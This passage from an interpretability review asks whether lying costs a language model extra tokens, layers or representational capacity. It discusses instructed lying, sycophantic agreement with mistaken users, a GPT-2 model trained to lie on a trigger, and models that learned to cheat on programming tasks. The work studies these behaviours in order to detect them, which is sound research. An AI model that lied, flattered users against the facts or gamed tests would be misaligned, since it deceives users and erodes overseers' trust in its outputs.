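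Models differ widely in how many of the attention heads most important for instructed lying are also among the most important for agreeing with mistaken users. The overlap was 25 of 34 heads in Qwen3-8B and 6 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B. The Gemma-2-2B figure is barely more than the 5 of 15 that Pandey found for a task with no judgement of correctness.

Ablation can also miss parts of a model that influence its behaviour. In Pandey's tests at 70 billion parameters, replacing the outputs of the shared heads with their averages no longer had a clear effect on behaviour, although patching showed that the heads still influenced it. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since other parts can do the same job. Redundancy may also explain the truthful answers in Huan's experiment. The model could process the truth at the dummy positions and also have it available elsewhere, such as at the question mark,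 where the logit lens had already shown "Canberra". Disabling the dummy positions would then do no visible harm, even if the model normally used them.

### Computation at positions without content

Experiments with filler tokens show more directly that models can compute at positions whose text is meaningless. Researchers insert dots or a counting sequence between a question and its answer and check whether accuracy improves. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises early tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without. Small transformers could benefit, but only after special training.

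Newer models can benefit without it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 or more filler items. On small systems of equations, it rose from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question did not help, which suggests that the filler positions must come late enough to attend to the question.

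Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3% or 4% at the same layer, and 13% to 18% went to the filler positions, which attended to the question. The logit lens showed intermediate results at the filler positions, such as a retrieved fact. This route from the question through the filler to the answer resembles the one Huan and colleagues proposed for lies.

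Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on these results by transplanting the stored attention data at the filler positions from one question to another. Both questions required adding the same number, but to different facts. With 100 dots as filler, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Filler positions can therefore hold results that an honest answer depends on, so this kind of scratchpad is not unique to lying.

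Unlike dummy tokens, filler tokens add computation. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so each filler token takes roughly 74 billion operations, not counting attention. The benefit varies by model and task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic with and without the numbers 1 to 100 as filler.

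| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multi-step arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Multi-step arithmetic | 51.0% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Multi-step arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 98.5% | 100% |

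Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most, from 61.7% to 91.7% on multi-step arithmetic. But the researchers could not insert the filler into the answer themselves through its interface, and they warn that this may have biased the result. The same warning applies to the two GPT models.

Researchers could use filler dots to measure how many extra positions a model needs to lie. The questions would need yes/no answers, because a model can give a wrong number without working out the right one. To lie reliably about whether Mozart's age at death plus 93 is even, a model has to work out that the sum is 128 before answering "no". Researchers would vary the number of dots and compare how many the model needs to reach a given success rate when it answers truthfully, when it lies, and when the prompt openly swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no". If lying needed more dots than the open swap, the difference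 would be a measure of the extra computation deception requires.

Even if extra dots help a model lie, the model may not be using them to compute the lie. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler still helped Qwen3-235B with multiplication when they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the text. Those positions had no access to the question, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a change in how the model distributed its attention. An experiment on lying would have to block the same connections and count only the part of the benefit that disappears as evidence that the model used the filler to compute the lie.

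## At which layer true and false answers settle

A lie might require more layers, rather than more token positions, than the truth does. Every token in a fixed-depth transformer passes through all the layers, but the model's answer may stop changing long before the last layer.

The settling layer is the layer from which a model's provisional prediction stays close to its final one. By this measure, a model uses more of its depth when its answer settles later.

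### From prediction depth to the tuned lens

Prediction depth comes from research on image classifiers. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) took the vector that a trained network computes for an image at each layer and found the 30 training images with the most similar vectors. They used the most common label among those 30 as the layer's prediction. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this prediction matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer. It was small for typical images and large for confusing or mislabelled ones. An image's prediction depth was also similar across networks trained from different random starting points.

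Researchers usually read a language model's provisional answer with the logit lens. This fails if an earlier layer stores its prediction in a form that the network's final step cannot decode. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). An answer may therefore seem to settle late only because the logit lens could not decode the earlier layers. The tuned lens adds a small trained translation for each layer, which converts the layer's vector into a form the final step can decode. Its predictions are closer to the model's final ones.

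### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used settling to measure how much effort a model puts into its reasoning. For each token the model writes, they apply the logit lens after every layer and compare the provisional probabilities p_l with the final ones p_L. Their measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

D_l = H((p_L + p_l) / 2) − ½ H(p_L) − ½ H(p_l)

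where H is entropy. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

Under this definition, a token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. It counts as a deep-thinking token if that layer is at least 0.85 × L, rounded up, where L is the number of layers. In a 32-layer model, that means layer 28 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response, so a 500-token response with 60 deep-thinking tokens has a ratio of 0.12.

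In one response from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled in fairly shallow layers, while numbers after an equals sign settled much deeper. Once the answer, 13, had appeared in the text, it settled in gradually shallower layers.

Chen and colleagues tested eight configurations of reasoning models on four sets of hard maths and science problems, with 25 responses to each question. For each model and problem set, they sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy. Accuracy had an average correlation of 0.687 with the ratio and −0.594 with the number of tokens, so longer responses were usually less accurate.

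Each of these correlations rests on only five points, and averaging within groups hides most of the variation between responses. With five points, a correlation has to be about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The consistency of the results is better evidence, since 30 of the 32 correlations were positive. One of the exceptions was large, at −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on a set of competition problems. The relationship was also flatter with a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

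A high ratio may partly reflect which words a response contains. A text with many numbers and few connecting words would score higher even if each number were easy for the model. A comparison of lies with truths should therefore use the answer token itself, or texts with a similar mix of words.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate how a 32-layer model's provisional answer to the question about Australia's capital might develop under a truthful prompt and a lying one. The example assumes that the last layer gives its answer nearly all the probability, so the divergence depends only on how much probability the earlier layer gives that answer.

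| Layer | Truthful prompt: "Canberra" | Divergence from final | Lying prompt: "Sydney" | Divergence from final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 0.93 | 2% | 0.93 |
| 17 | 20% | 0.61 | 5% | 0.85 |
| 18 | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.85 |
| 24 | 90% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.76 |
| 27 | 95% | 0.03 | 20% | 0.61 |
| 28 | 95% | 0.03 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 32 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

If the probabilities rise steadily between these rows, the true answer settles at layer 18 and the lie at layer 28. Only the lie is then a deep-thinking token. The threshold is lenient, because a layer passes it once it gives the final answer about 30% of the probability.

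Suppose that "Sydney" had also reached 40% at layer 12 and then fallen back. Chen and colleagues' rule would put the settling layer at 12, because it takes the first layer that comes within the threshold. The definition used here puts it at 28, because the prediction stays close to the final one only from that layer on. Prediction depth also uses this stricter rule. The difference matters for lies because a false answer may well appear, give way to the truth and then return.

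### Whether lies settle later

No published study seems to have compared the settling layers of lies with those of a matched control. It would be easy to miss one, because the measure is new and related work goes by several names. The available evidence comes from experiments that measured something close to settling.

The closest test measures how often the provisional answer changes. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer model, to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and to answer wrongly when it did. Nyoma trained a second model on only the wrong answers, then counted how many different tokens the logit lens ranked first across the upper layers. A randomly chosen lie had a higher count than a randomly chosen honest answer 92% of the time, and a higher count than one of the second model's wrong answers 97% of the time.

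The second model is a useful control because it shows that wrong answers alone do not cause the instability. But only the prompts for lies contained a trigger, so the trigger itself may have caused the instability. Most of the changes were also not from the truth to the lie, since the logit lens recovered the true answer from intermediate layers in only 5% to 15% of cases. And a higher count of changes need not mean that the model settles later. A model that goes through three candidates and settles on the third by layer 8 has a higher count than one that keeps a single wrong candidate until layer 11, but it settles earlier.

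Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, used better-matched prompts. They asked models to judge statements "True" or "False" under a neutral, a truthful or a deceptive instruction. The truthful and deceptive versions had almost the same wording, and with two options there was only one possible lie. At each layer the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, to predict the answer the instruction called for. Its accuracy peaked at about layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and about layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B under all three instructions.

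The probe could not have detected a delay in settling on a lie, so the matching peaks don't show that lies settle no later than truths. Under the deceptive instruction, the required answer is always the opposite of the true one, so a probe that detects whether a statement is true can predict the lie perfectly once its two labels are swapped. The peaks show that the truth becomes readable at about the same layer in all three conditions, which could happen even if the model switched to the lie ten layers later. Long and colleagues suspect that later layers make the switch by raising the score of the opposite token.

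When told to lie in their tests, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the true answer for 10% of plain statements and 32% of negated ones, and Mistral-7B did so for 92% of plain statements. In any future study, an average settling layer for the deceptive prompt would mix lies with true answers unless the researcher first removed the true ones.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that separates true from false statements when the model is told to lie began to diverge from the equivalent direction under honest instructions at about layer 9. Individual runs also began to diverge there. Part of this divergence came from the instruction itself. When the model was told to lie but told the truth, its activations still matched those of successful lies along the direction that separates honest from lying prompts. Layer 9 is therefore closer to where the instruction takes effect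 than to where the answer settles.

The turn continues through the middle layers. If the answer also keeps changing through those layers, a lie about a known fact could settle later than the truth. But an honest answer that reworks known information might settle just as late, since the same turn occurs in the viewpoint task described in the previous section.

Campbell and colleagues measured roughly when the answer reaches the output in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, an older and larger model with 80 layers. They calculated how much each layer's attention output directly raised the score of one answer over the other. Layers before 40 contributed almost nothing, and layers 45 to 75 contributed most of the increase. Campbell and colleagues describe this pattern for the honest and lying prompts together, so any difference in timing was too small for them to remark on. A range this wide could still hide a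 delay of a few layers.

### Wrong answers that follow a user's opinion

Studies of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong, have tracked the model's answer from layer to layer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions, with or without a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B". The opinion was always wrong, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

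To see when the opinion took hold, Wang and colleagues read the scores of the four options at each layer with the logit lens and rescaled them:

decision score of x = (l_x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

where l_x is the score of option x. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in layers 1 to 10, with or without the opinion. The two conditions separated at around layers 16 to 19. Without the opinion the correct answer pulled ahead, and with it the user's answer did.

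When the prompt contained an opinion, the curves show no strong lead for the correct answer at any layer. The opinion seems to have kept the correct answer from emerging, whereas the title suggests that the model first reaches it and then discards it. The sycophantic answer need not have settled later than the correct one, since the two developed over the same layers.

The decision score is also a poor measure of how strong a preference is. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.10, which are close to a four-way tie, become 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and so do scores of 0, 1, 2 and 10, which amount to a near-certain choice.

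Wang and colleagues also measured how far the full next-token distributions differed between the two conditions. The difference stayed negligible until the final layers. They place its peak in Llama at about layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in another. To test for a causal effect, they copied the layer-32 activations from runs without the opinion into runs with it, which reduced sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap raised it to 47%. However, Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so the swap replaces the vector that the model decodes into its answer. The result confirms that the last vector carries the answer but is little evidence of where the model formed it.

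*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) provides better evidence of a late override, using prompts that contained worked examples with false labels. Predictions from intermediate layers were more accurate than the final ones, because attention heads in later layers copied the false labels. Nobody had told the model to lie, so the same pattern in lies would not be specific to deception.

Other researchers have concluded that sycophantic models register the user's mistake, as Pandey did from the attention heads described in the previous section. That can be true even if the correct answer never takes the lead. As *Overthinking the Truth* explains, a probe shows that information is present somewhere in the activations, whereas the logit lens shows whether it points towards a particular output. Model size may also matter. In Pandey's logit-lens readings of three models, the excess signal in the middle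 layers fell from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to zero in Llama-3.1-70B.

### What a late settling layer can mean

Even a clear delay would not show what the model was doing in the meantime. In the invented example, "Sydney" has 10% of the probability at layer 24, and the divergence is 0.76 whether the other 90% belongs to "Canberra" or is spread over "Perth", "Melbourne" and "Brisbane". In the first case the model has yet to replace the true answer, while in the second it has already ruled out the true answer and has only to settle on a false one.

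Predictions that settle in later layers are often more uncertain. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different parts of the same data and found that predictions made in later layers were less accurate and varied more from network to network. Chen and colleagues found instead that more late settling went with better answers. The two results are compatible, because a late decision about one picture may reflect doubt, while many tokens that settle late in a long solution may reflect useful calculation. A lie that settles in a late layer could therefore be hard to produce, or it could just be one of several about equally good options.

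The settling layer is where the output word becomes readable, which can be many layers after the model has the information that determines it. In ablation experiments by Huan and colleagues, the final position read the information needed for the lie at around layer 13 of 32. The later layers may have done little more than turn a completed choice into a word.

Settling on an answer at a later layer doesn't add any arithmetic either. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ten layers between where the true answer settles and where the false one does in the example would take about 4.4 billion operations, excluding attention over the context, but the model runs those layers whether its answer is true or false.

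A fair test could use Long and colleagues' true/false statements and add the open reversal of labels described in the previous section. The researcher would keep only the responses that followed the instruction, use a tuned lens to read the prediction at each layer, and record the layer from which it stays close to the final prediction. If truthful answers settled at layer 18, openly reversed ones at 23 and lies at 24, then five of the six extra layers for lies would be due to reversing the answer and one to deception.

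### Models whose depth varies

A lie that settles at a later layer could take more computation in an early-exit model, which checks its provisional answer between layers and skips the remaining layers once the answer meets some standard, such as a minimum probability. Designers of these models assume that easier inputs need fewer layers. If an early-exit version of Llama 3.1 8B stopped exactly at the settling layers in the example, the lie would go through 28 layers and the truth through 18, so the lie would take 56% more layer computation. On an otherwise idle machine, the difference should show up in the response time.

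The actual reduction in computation would be smaller, because the model needs a way to detect when to stop. The settling layer is defined by comparison with the final prediction, which a model that exits early never computes. Checking a layer's prediction by turning its vector into probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes about 1.05 billion operations in Llama 3.1 8B, more than running two layers. Doing this after every layer would take more computation than the layers themselves, so a practical design has to check rarely or use a test that needs fewer operations.

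Early exit could also change what the model answers. Suppose that under the lying prompt "Canberra" had 60% of the probability at layer 20, and the model stopped as soon as any token passed 50%. It would tell the truth because it would stop before the lie had formed. Similarly, in *Overthinking the Truth*, answers taken from earlier layers were more often correct. A study of exit depth would therefore also have to report how often the model actually lied.

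Looped and recurrent-depth models run the same group of layers repeatedly. If the designer fixes the number of repetitions, a lie and a truth take the same amount of computation, as in an ordinary transformer. If the model repeats the layers until its vector stops changing, a lie could take more repetitions, and therefore more arithmetic and time.

The experiments on lying and sycophancy in this section all used fixed-depth models, so none measured exit depth under deception. In a model that can stop at different layers, exit depth could be measured directly, without a lens. The experiment would still need a control, such as the open request for the country's largest city described in the previous section.

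## Whether holding both the truth and the lie uses up representational capacity

Even if a lie adds no tokens and the model settles on it no later than it would on the truth, lying could still use extra representational capacity. If a model keeps "Canberra" in its residual stream while it prepares to answer "Sydney", both answers share the same 4,096 numbers with everything else the model needs at that position. This matters only if the model still represents the truth when it lies, and if the residual stream is full enough for one more item to make a difference.

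### Features as overlapping directions

A feature is a property that a model represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the answer is Canberra". In the usual account, each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, and the residual vector is the sum of the active features. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the whole vector with the feature's direction, multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

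When two features are stored along perpendicular directions, neither affects the reading of the other, because the directions have a dot product of zero. But a space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and models seem to use many more features than that. Long and colleagues, for example, analysed Llama-3.1-8B with a dictionary of about 128,000 features per layer. Most researchers explain this by superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This works because only a small fraction of the features are active at once.

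The overlap causes interference. Suppose the directions for "Canberra" and "in French" have a dot product of 0.02. Whenever the text is in French, a layer that measures the Canberra direction gets a reading of 0.02, even if the text doesn't concern Canberra. One error of this size is harmless, but every active feature adds an error of its own to the reading.

### How much interference three more features cause

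If the directions are random and have length 1, the dot product of any two is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The errors are positive as often as negative, so they partly cancel. With k other features active, each at strength 1, the typical total error is

interference ≈ √(k / d)

For 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the interference is √(100 / 4,096), or 0.156. A feature that is present gives a reading of about 1, typically off by 0.156. If lying adds three features (the truth, the lie and the intent to lie), the interference rises about 1.5%, to √(103 / 4,096), or 0.159. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a layer that treats any reading above 0.5 as "present" would then make about eight mistakes in 10,000 readings instead of about seven.

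Lying accounts for only part of this small increase. An honest answer also requires the truth, and an instruction to be honest also takes a feature. Compared with that baseline, a lie adds one feature instead of three, and interference rises by 0.5%. Asking openly for the country's largest city also involves Canberra, Sydney and an unusual instruction, so the estimated interference is the same as for a lie.

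The true cost could be larger if the assumptions are wrong. Each feature adds the square of its strength to the k under the square root, so three features three times as strong as the others would add 27 and raise the interference by 13%, to 0.176.

The directions in a trained model also aren't random. Training may separate features that often occur together, which would reduce interference, but similar things tend to have similar directions. If the dot product of "Canberra" and "Sydney" were 0.3, each would cause almost twice as much error in the other as 100 random features combined. This would make the two cities harder to distinguish but would hardly affect how well the model represents unrelated information.

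The estimate also assumes that the model can use the whole residual stream. A narrower channel shared by fewer features would fill up more easily.

| Features already active | Dimensions | Interference before | With three more | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,096 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 4,096 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 5.8% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 22% |
| 6 | 64 | 0.306 | 0.375 | 22% |

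The percentage increase in interference depends only on how many features were already active, but whether it does any harm also depends on the number of dimensions. In the third row, interference rises by 22% but is still very low, while in the last row it is high enough to cause frequent errors.

### Whether the truth is still there when the model lies

Long and colleagues infer from the probes described in the previous section that a model told to deceive keeps the factual information. But when there are only two possible answers, the true one determines the false one, so a model can represent "the statement is true" and "give the wrong answer" without a further feature for the lie. To show that a model holds both, an experiment would need open-ended questions and separate probes for the true answer ("Canberra") and the false one ("Sydney").

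Another experiment tested whether a probe could recover the truth when a model gave false answers without being asked to. The researchers had Qwen2.5 32B reason about whether a blogger was male or female and commit to an answer. They sampled 16 answers per post, kept 34 that were persuasive but wrong, and trained a probe on the bloggers' actual genders. On the 34 posts, the probe recovered the true gender 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

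With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 85%. The probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Its accuracy shows that information about the true gender was available at the start, but not that the model still held it while arguing for the wrong gender. These answers also may not have been lies. In an earlier run on 400 posts, the model was right 71% of the time, close to the probe's 74%. A model that usually guesses correctly but occasionally samples a wrong answer would produce a similar result.

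A probe can find information the model never uses, so a better test is to remove the information and see what fails. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction in each layer for every token in the vocabulary. Adding that direction to the residual stream makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to say the token now or later.

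The researchers wrote sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country described or a country *not* described. The researchers kept 63 items on which it could do both reliably, then removed the J-lens direction for the implied answer, which is "France" in this example.

Removing the direction for France in the earlier middle layers barely affected the model's ability to name France. But when the model was supposed to avoid France, the removal made it about five times as likely to say "France". That rate had been low because the researchers had selected items with a failure probability of at most 15%. Removing the direction for another country, with a disturbance of the same size, had a much smaller effect. The model therefore seems to need a representation of the answer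 it has to avoid.

This fits the psychologists' account of lying, but the model did not deceive anyone in the experiment. Naming a country that a sentence does not describe is an honest task, very similar to the control proposed in the first section, "Which of these cities is not the capital of Australia?" If holding the truth while lying uses representational capacity, this honest task uses the same amount.

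### Different features or more features

A lie does not necessarily take up room that other information needed just because a classifier can distinguish lying from honesty in a model's activations, or because different features are active when the model lies. A single feature that marks an instruction to lie would be enough for detection, and the residual stream could hold it with no loss to anything else.

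Most of Long and colleagues' results concern differences in representation. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each layer, they averaged the feature activations over a whole dataset under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, then compared the averages.

In Llama, the truthful and neutral averages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The deceptive averages moved sharply away from the truthful ones between layers 10 and 16. The same thing happened with a noisier set of general claims. On that set, the simpler method of plotting activations along their two main axes of variation could not separate true statements from false ones.

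Some of this change may come from the instruction rather than the lie. The averages covered every response, including those in which the model failed to lie, and Llama still judged 30% of the general claims correctly when told to be deceptive. The neutral condition doesn't control for this, because a chat model answers honestly by default, so telling it to be truthful doesn't change its task. An open instruction to swap the labels "True" and "False" would have matched the deceptive instruction more closely.

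Long and colleagues also measured feature overlap, which is the number of features active in both conditions divided by the number active in either. Low overlap shows that the active features changed, but not that their number increased. For example, an honest run and a deceptive run could each have 100 active features and share only 20 of them.

| Lying run | Total active | Overlap with honest run |
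|---|---|---|
| 60 of the same features and 40 new ones | 100 | 0.43 |
| All 100 of the same features and 20 new ones | 120 | 0.83 |

The run with less overlap has no more features than the honest run, while the one with more overlap has 20 more. Lying can also switch features off. At layer 16, some of the features that responded most to the instruction were active almost only when the model was told to be honest. If lying switches off enough features, it could leave more capacity free than telling the truth does.

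Counting active features in honest and lying runs would be more informative, but researchers would have to count them one token at a time. Long and colleagues treated a feature as active if its average activation over the dataset exceeded one millionth, so a feature that appeared for one statement in a thousand could count as much as one that appeared for all of them. Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active for every token, so their per-token counts could never differ between honest and lying runs.

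Researchers could instead compare dimensionality, the number of dimensions needed to capture, say, 90% of the variation between responses. For a fair comparison, honest and lying runs need the same number of acceptable answers. If honest runs all end in "Canberra" and lying runs end in "Sydney", "Perth" or "Melbourne", the lying runs will vary along more dimensions even if no single lie uses more capacity than the truth.

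### A shared channel with limited capacity

The 1.5% estimate treats the residual stream as one large store. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a small part of it instead works as a channel that many parts of the network can read from and write to. They call this channel the J-space and compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The J-space consists of the activations that can be formed by adding together a small number of J-lens directions.

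Their evidence that the network shares this channel comes from swapping one concept for another. When they replaced the direction for France with the one for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent, although these questions presumably rely on different parts of the network. In 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model's answer matched the new concept 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. Country swaps almost always worked, and number swaps never worked at the normal strength.

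When applied most strongly, removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every position reduced accuracy on questions that require an unstated intermediate step to nearly zero, but left accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU about the same. A new lie would probably depend on these directions, because the model has to combine a fact with an unusual instruction, but a lie that training has made routine might not. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same possibility for misaligned behaviour that a model has practised enough.

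The channel's capacity was measured in several ways, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results apply to the middle layers, about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions active at one position in one layer | About 25 (median) |
| Share of the activations' variance | Never more than 10% |
| Unrelated words from a list, counted over all the middle layers | About 6 |
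| Unrelated words from a list, in a single layer | 1 or 2 |
| Words from a list with one shared category | Nearly all 80 |

Several of the 25 active directions can together express one concept, so they are not 25 separate ideas. The word counts come from lists of 80 words. Gurnee and colleagues read the J-lens at each comma and counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens. When the words were unrelated, the model kept only the last few. When they shared a category, almost the whole category appeared after the first few words, including members the model had not read yet. They conclude that the model was representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate items.

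Overlap between random directions cannot explain such a low limit. In these layers, the J-lens directions spread over most of the residual stream. If Claude had the same width as Llama, going from 25 active directions to 28 would raise the interference among them from 0.078 to 0.083, which should leave room for many more. Information outside the J-space also adds interference, but whether or not the model lies. The limit more likely comes from whatever controls which concepts enter the channel, a mechanism Gurnee and colleagues have not identified. A lie could therefore displace other information even if it causes negligible interference.

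### Whether a lie would crowd the channel

The word lists suggest that the truth and the lie might both fit in the J-space easily. A false answer usually belongs to the same category as the true one, as Sydney and Canberra do, and related words seem to enter the J-space as a group. After the model read just the word "shark", its top tokens included "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

The intent to deceive has no such connection with Australian cities, and a change of subject can quickly displace earlier information. When a colour followed eight animals in a list, most of the animals disappeared from the top tokens after that one word. An instruction to lie could also displace other information if it worked like a change of subject. But the list experiment may overstate the effect, because a model still needs the truth in order to lie, whereas it no longer needs the animals once the list moves to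 colours.

Gurnee and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model can hold two things at once. They had Claude copy a sentence while concentrating on two other concepts. When both were simple, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they interfered little with each other in the channel. At tokens where one concept ranked in the top ten, the other also did 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that measured the two in separate prompts.

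A calculation was harder to combine with another task. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the concept and the result appeared together at only 9% of such tokens, compared with 29% in the control. They mostly appeared at different tokens of the copied sentence. The result reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 95% of trials when the model only had to do the calculation, but in 72% when it also had to think about a concept.

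By analogy, holding a known truth and a ready-made lie might use almost no capacity, while working out a new lie might displace other information. A model that has to lie in its first word also can't spread the work over earlier words of its answer. However, the 95% and 72% figures measure what the J-lens could read, not how often the model would have answered correctly, which the next section covers.

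The J-lens readings of deceptive models don't establish displacement, though they can look like it too. Gurnee and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On an ordinary request to write a credit-card validator, an unaltered model's top tokens included "code" and "request", while the cheating models' were mostly words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". This is good evidence that a deceptive disposition is detectable, but any new word in a top-ten list pushes another off, even if the model still represents both.

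Information that does leave the channel may not be lost. Gurnee and colleagues point out that attention can retrieve what a model computed at earlier positions, so the model has less need to keep everything active at the current position. It could leave "Canberra" at the question mark, where Huan and colleagues found it with the logit lens, and retrieve it only when it had to rule out that answer.

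A direct test of displacement could combine the word lists with a lie. The prompt would give the model a few unrelated words to keep in mind, then ask for the capital of Australia with an instruction to answer truthfully, to lie, or to name the largest city instead. The researcher would count how many of the unrelated words the J-lens still showed just before the answer, using each word's score as well as its rank so that new words entering the ranking could not by themselves lower the count. Fewer words under the lie than under the truthful instruction would suggest that the lie had used capacity. The researcher could attribute the loss to deception only if the lie also left fewer words than the largest-city instruction did.

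## Accuracy on a second task performed at the same time

If a lie displaces other information inside a model, the model should make more mistakes on tasks that need that information. Psychologists look for such losses in people using dual-task experiments, in which they give participants two tasks at once and estimate the load of one from the drop in accuracy on the other.

The method suits a fixed-depth transformer because the model cannot take longer on a token when it has more work to do. If two tasks together need more of some resource than a forward pass provides, the model must make errors on at least one of them.

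### What two tasks compete for

A transformer can work on two unrelated tasks in the same layers, unlike a person, who has to divide time between them. Suppose that choosing a false capital takes 12 layers in sequence and adding two numbers takes 15. Neither task has to wait for the other, so a network can finish both by layer 15 instead of layer 27. The tasks do share the network's width: the residual stream at each position, the attention heads, and the narrow internal channel described in the previous section. Lost accuracy on the second task is therefore evidence that the tasks compete for width, but it is weak evidence of how many sequential steps a lie takes.

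The experimenter has to make the second task hard enough to use nearly all of the model's capacity, because a model with capacity to spare can deceive without losing accuracy on that task.

The test must also require the model to do both tasks in the same forward pass. A model that writes reasoning tokens can finish one task, record the result and start the other with its full capacity. If its accuracy still falls, the cause may be that the prompt is longer, or that the model misread an instruction or divided its tokens poorly between the tasks.

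### Counting with a second task

The most carefully controlled experiment is in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026). Dai and Fan showed models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. Written notes rarely help because the items are identical, so a note cannot show which item it refers to. In 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero.

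To test for interference, Dai and Fan gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash another task before the row of items and asked for two numbers, first the answer to that task and then the count. In one task, the model followed a chain of pointers from item to item. In others, it applied a rule to a row or grid of cells, at 60% of the size it could handle when given that task alone. The two controls were a grid with its answer printed in the prompt and a passage with an easy reading question. The table gives the average counting capacity over five measurements.

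| Task given with the count | Claude Sonnet 5 | Share of capacity alone | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Share of capacity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100% | 357 | 100% |
| Grid with the answer printed | 88 | 93% | 324 | 91% |
| Reading question | 85 | 90% | 367 | 103% |
| Pointer chain | 63 | 67% | 332 | 93% |
| Rule on a row | 87 | 92% | 387 | 108% |
| Rule on a grid | 84 | 89% | 291 | 81% |

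Only Claude's loss with the pointer chain is clearly due to the work of the second task. Its capacity fell by 32 items with the chain and by 7 with the grid with a printed answer, which takes almost no work, so following the chain accounts for about 25 items. Gemini lost 66 items with the grid rule and 33 with the printed answer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Repeating the measurements mattered as much as including the controls. In single measurements, the rule on a row appeared to cut capacity by 36% in Gemini and 28% in Claude. Over five measurements, neither model did worse with the rule than with the controls. An experiment on lying that measured each condition only once could easily show a drop in capacity this large by chance.

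Accuracy can also drop on the other task. Claude counted about as well with the grid rule as with the controls, but it solved only 65% of the grids. Anyone who looked only at the counts would have concluded that the two tasks did not interfere.

Both models could reason in tokens before they answered. Gemini does so by default in this setting, and Claude typically wrote about 800 reasoning tokens when it had to solve a grid. The losses therefore need not come from competition within a forward pass. Dai and Fan acknowledge that their results do not show whether the interference comes from a shared resource or from something else.

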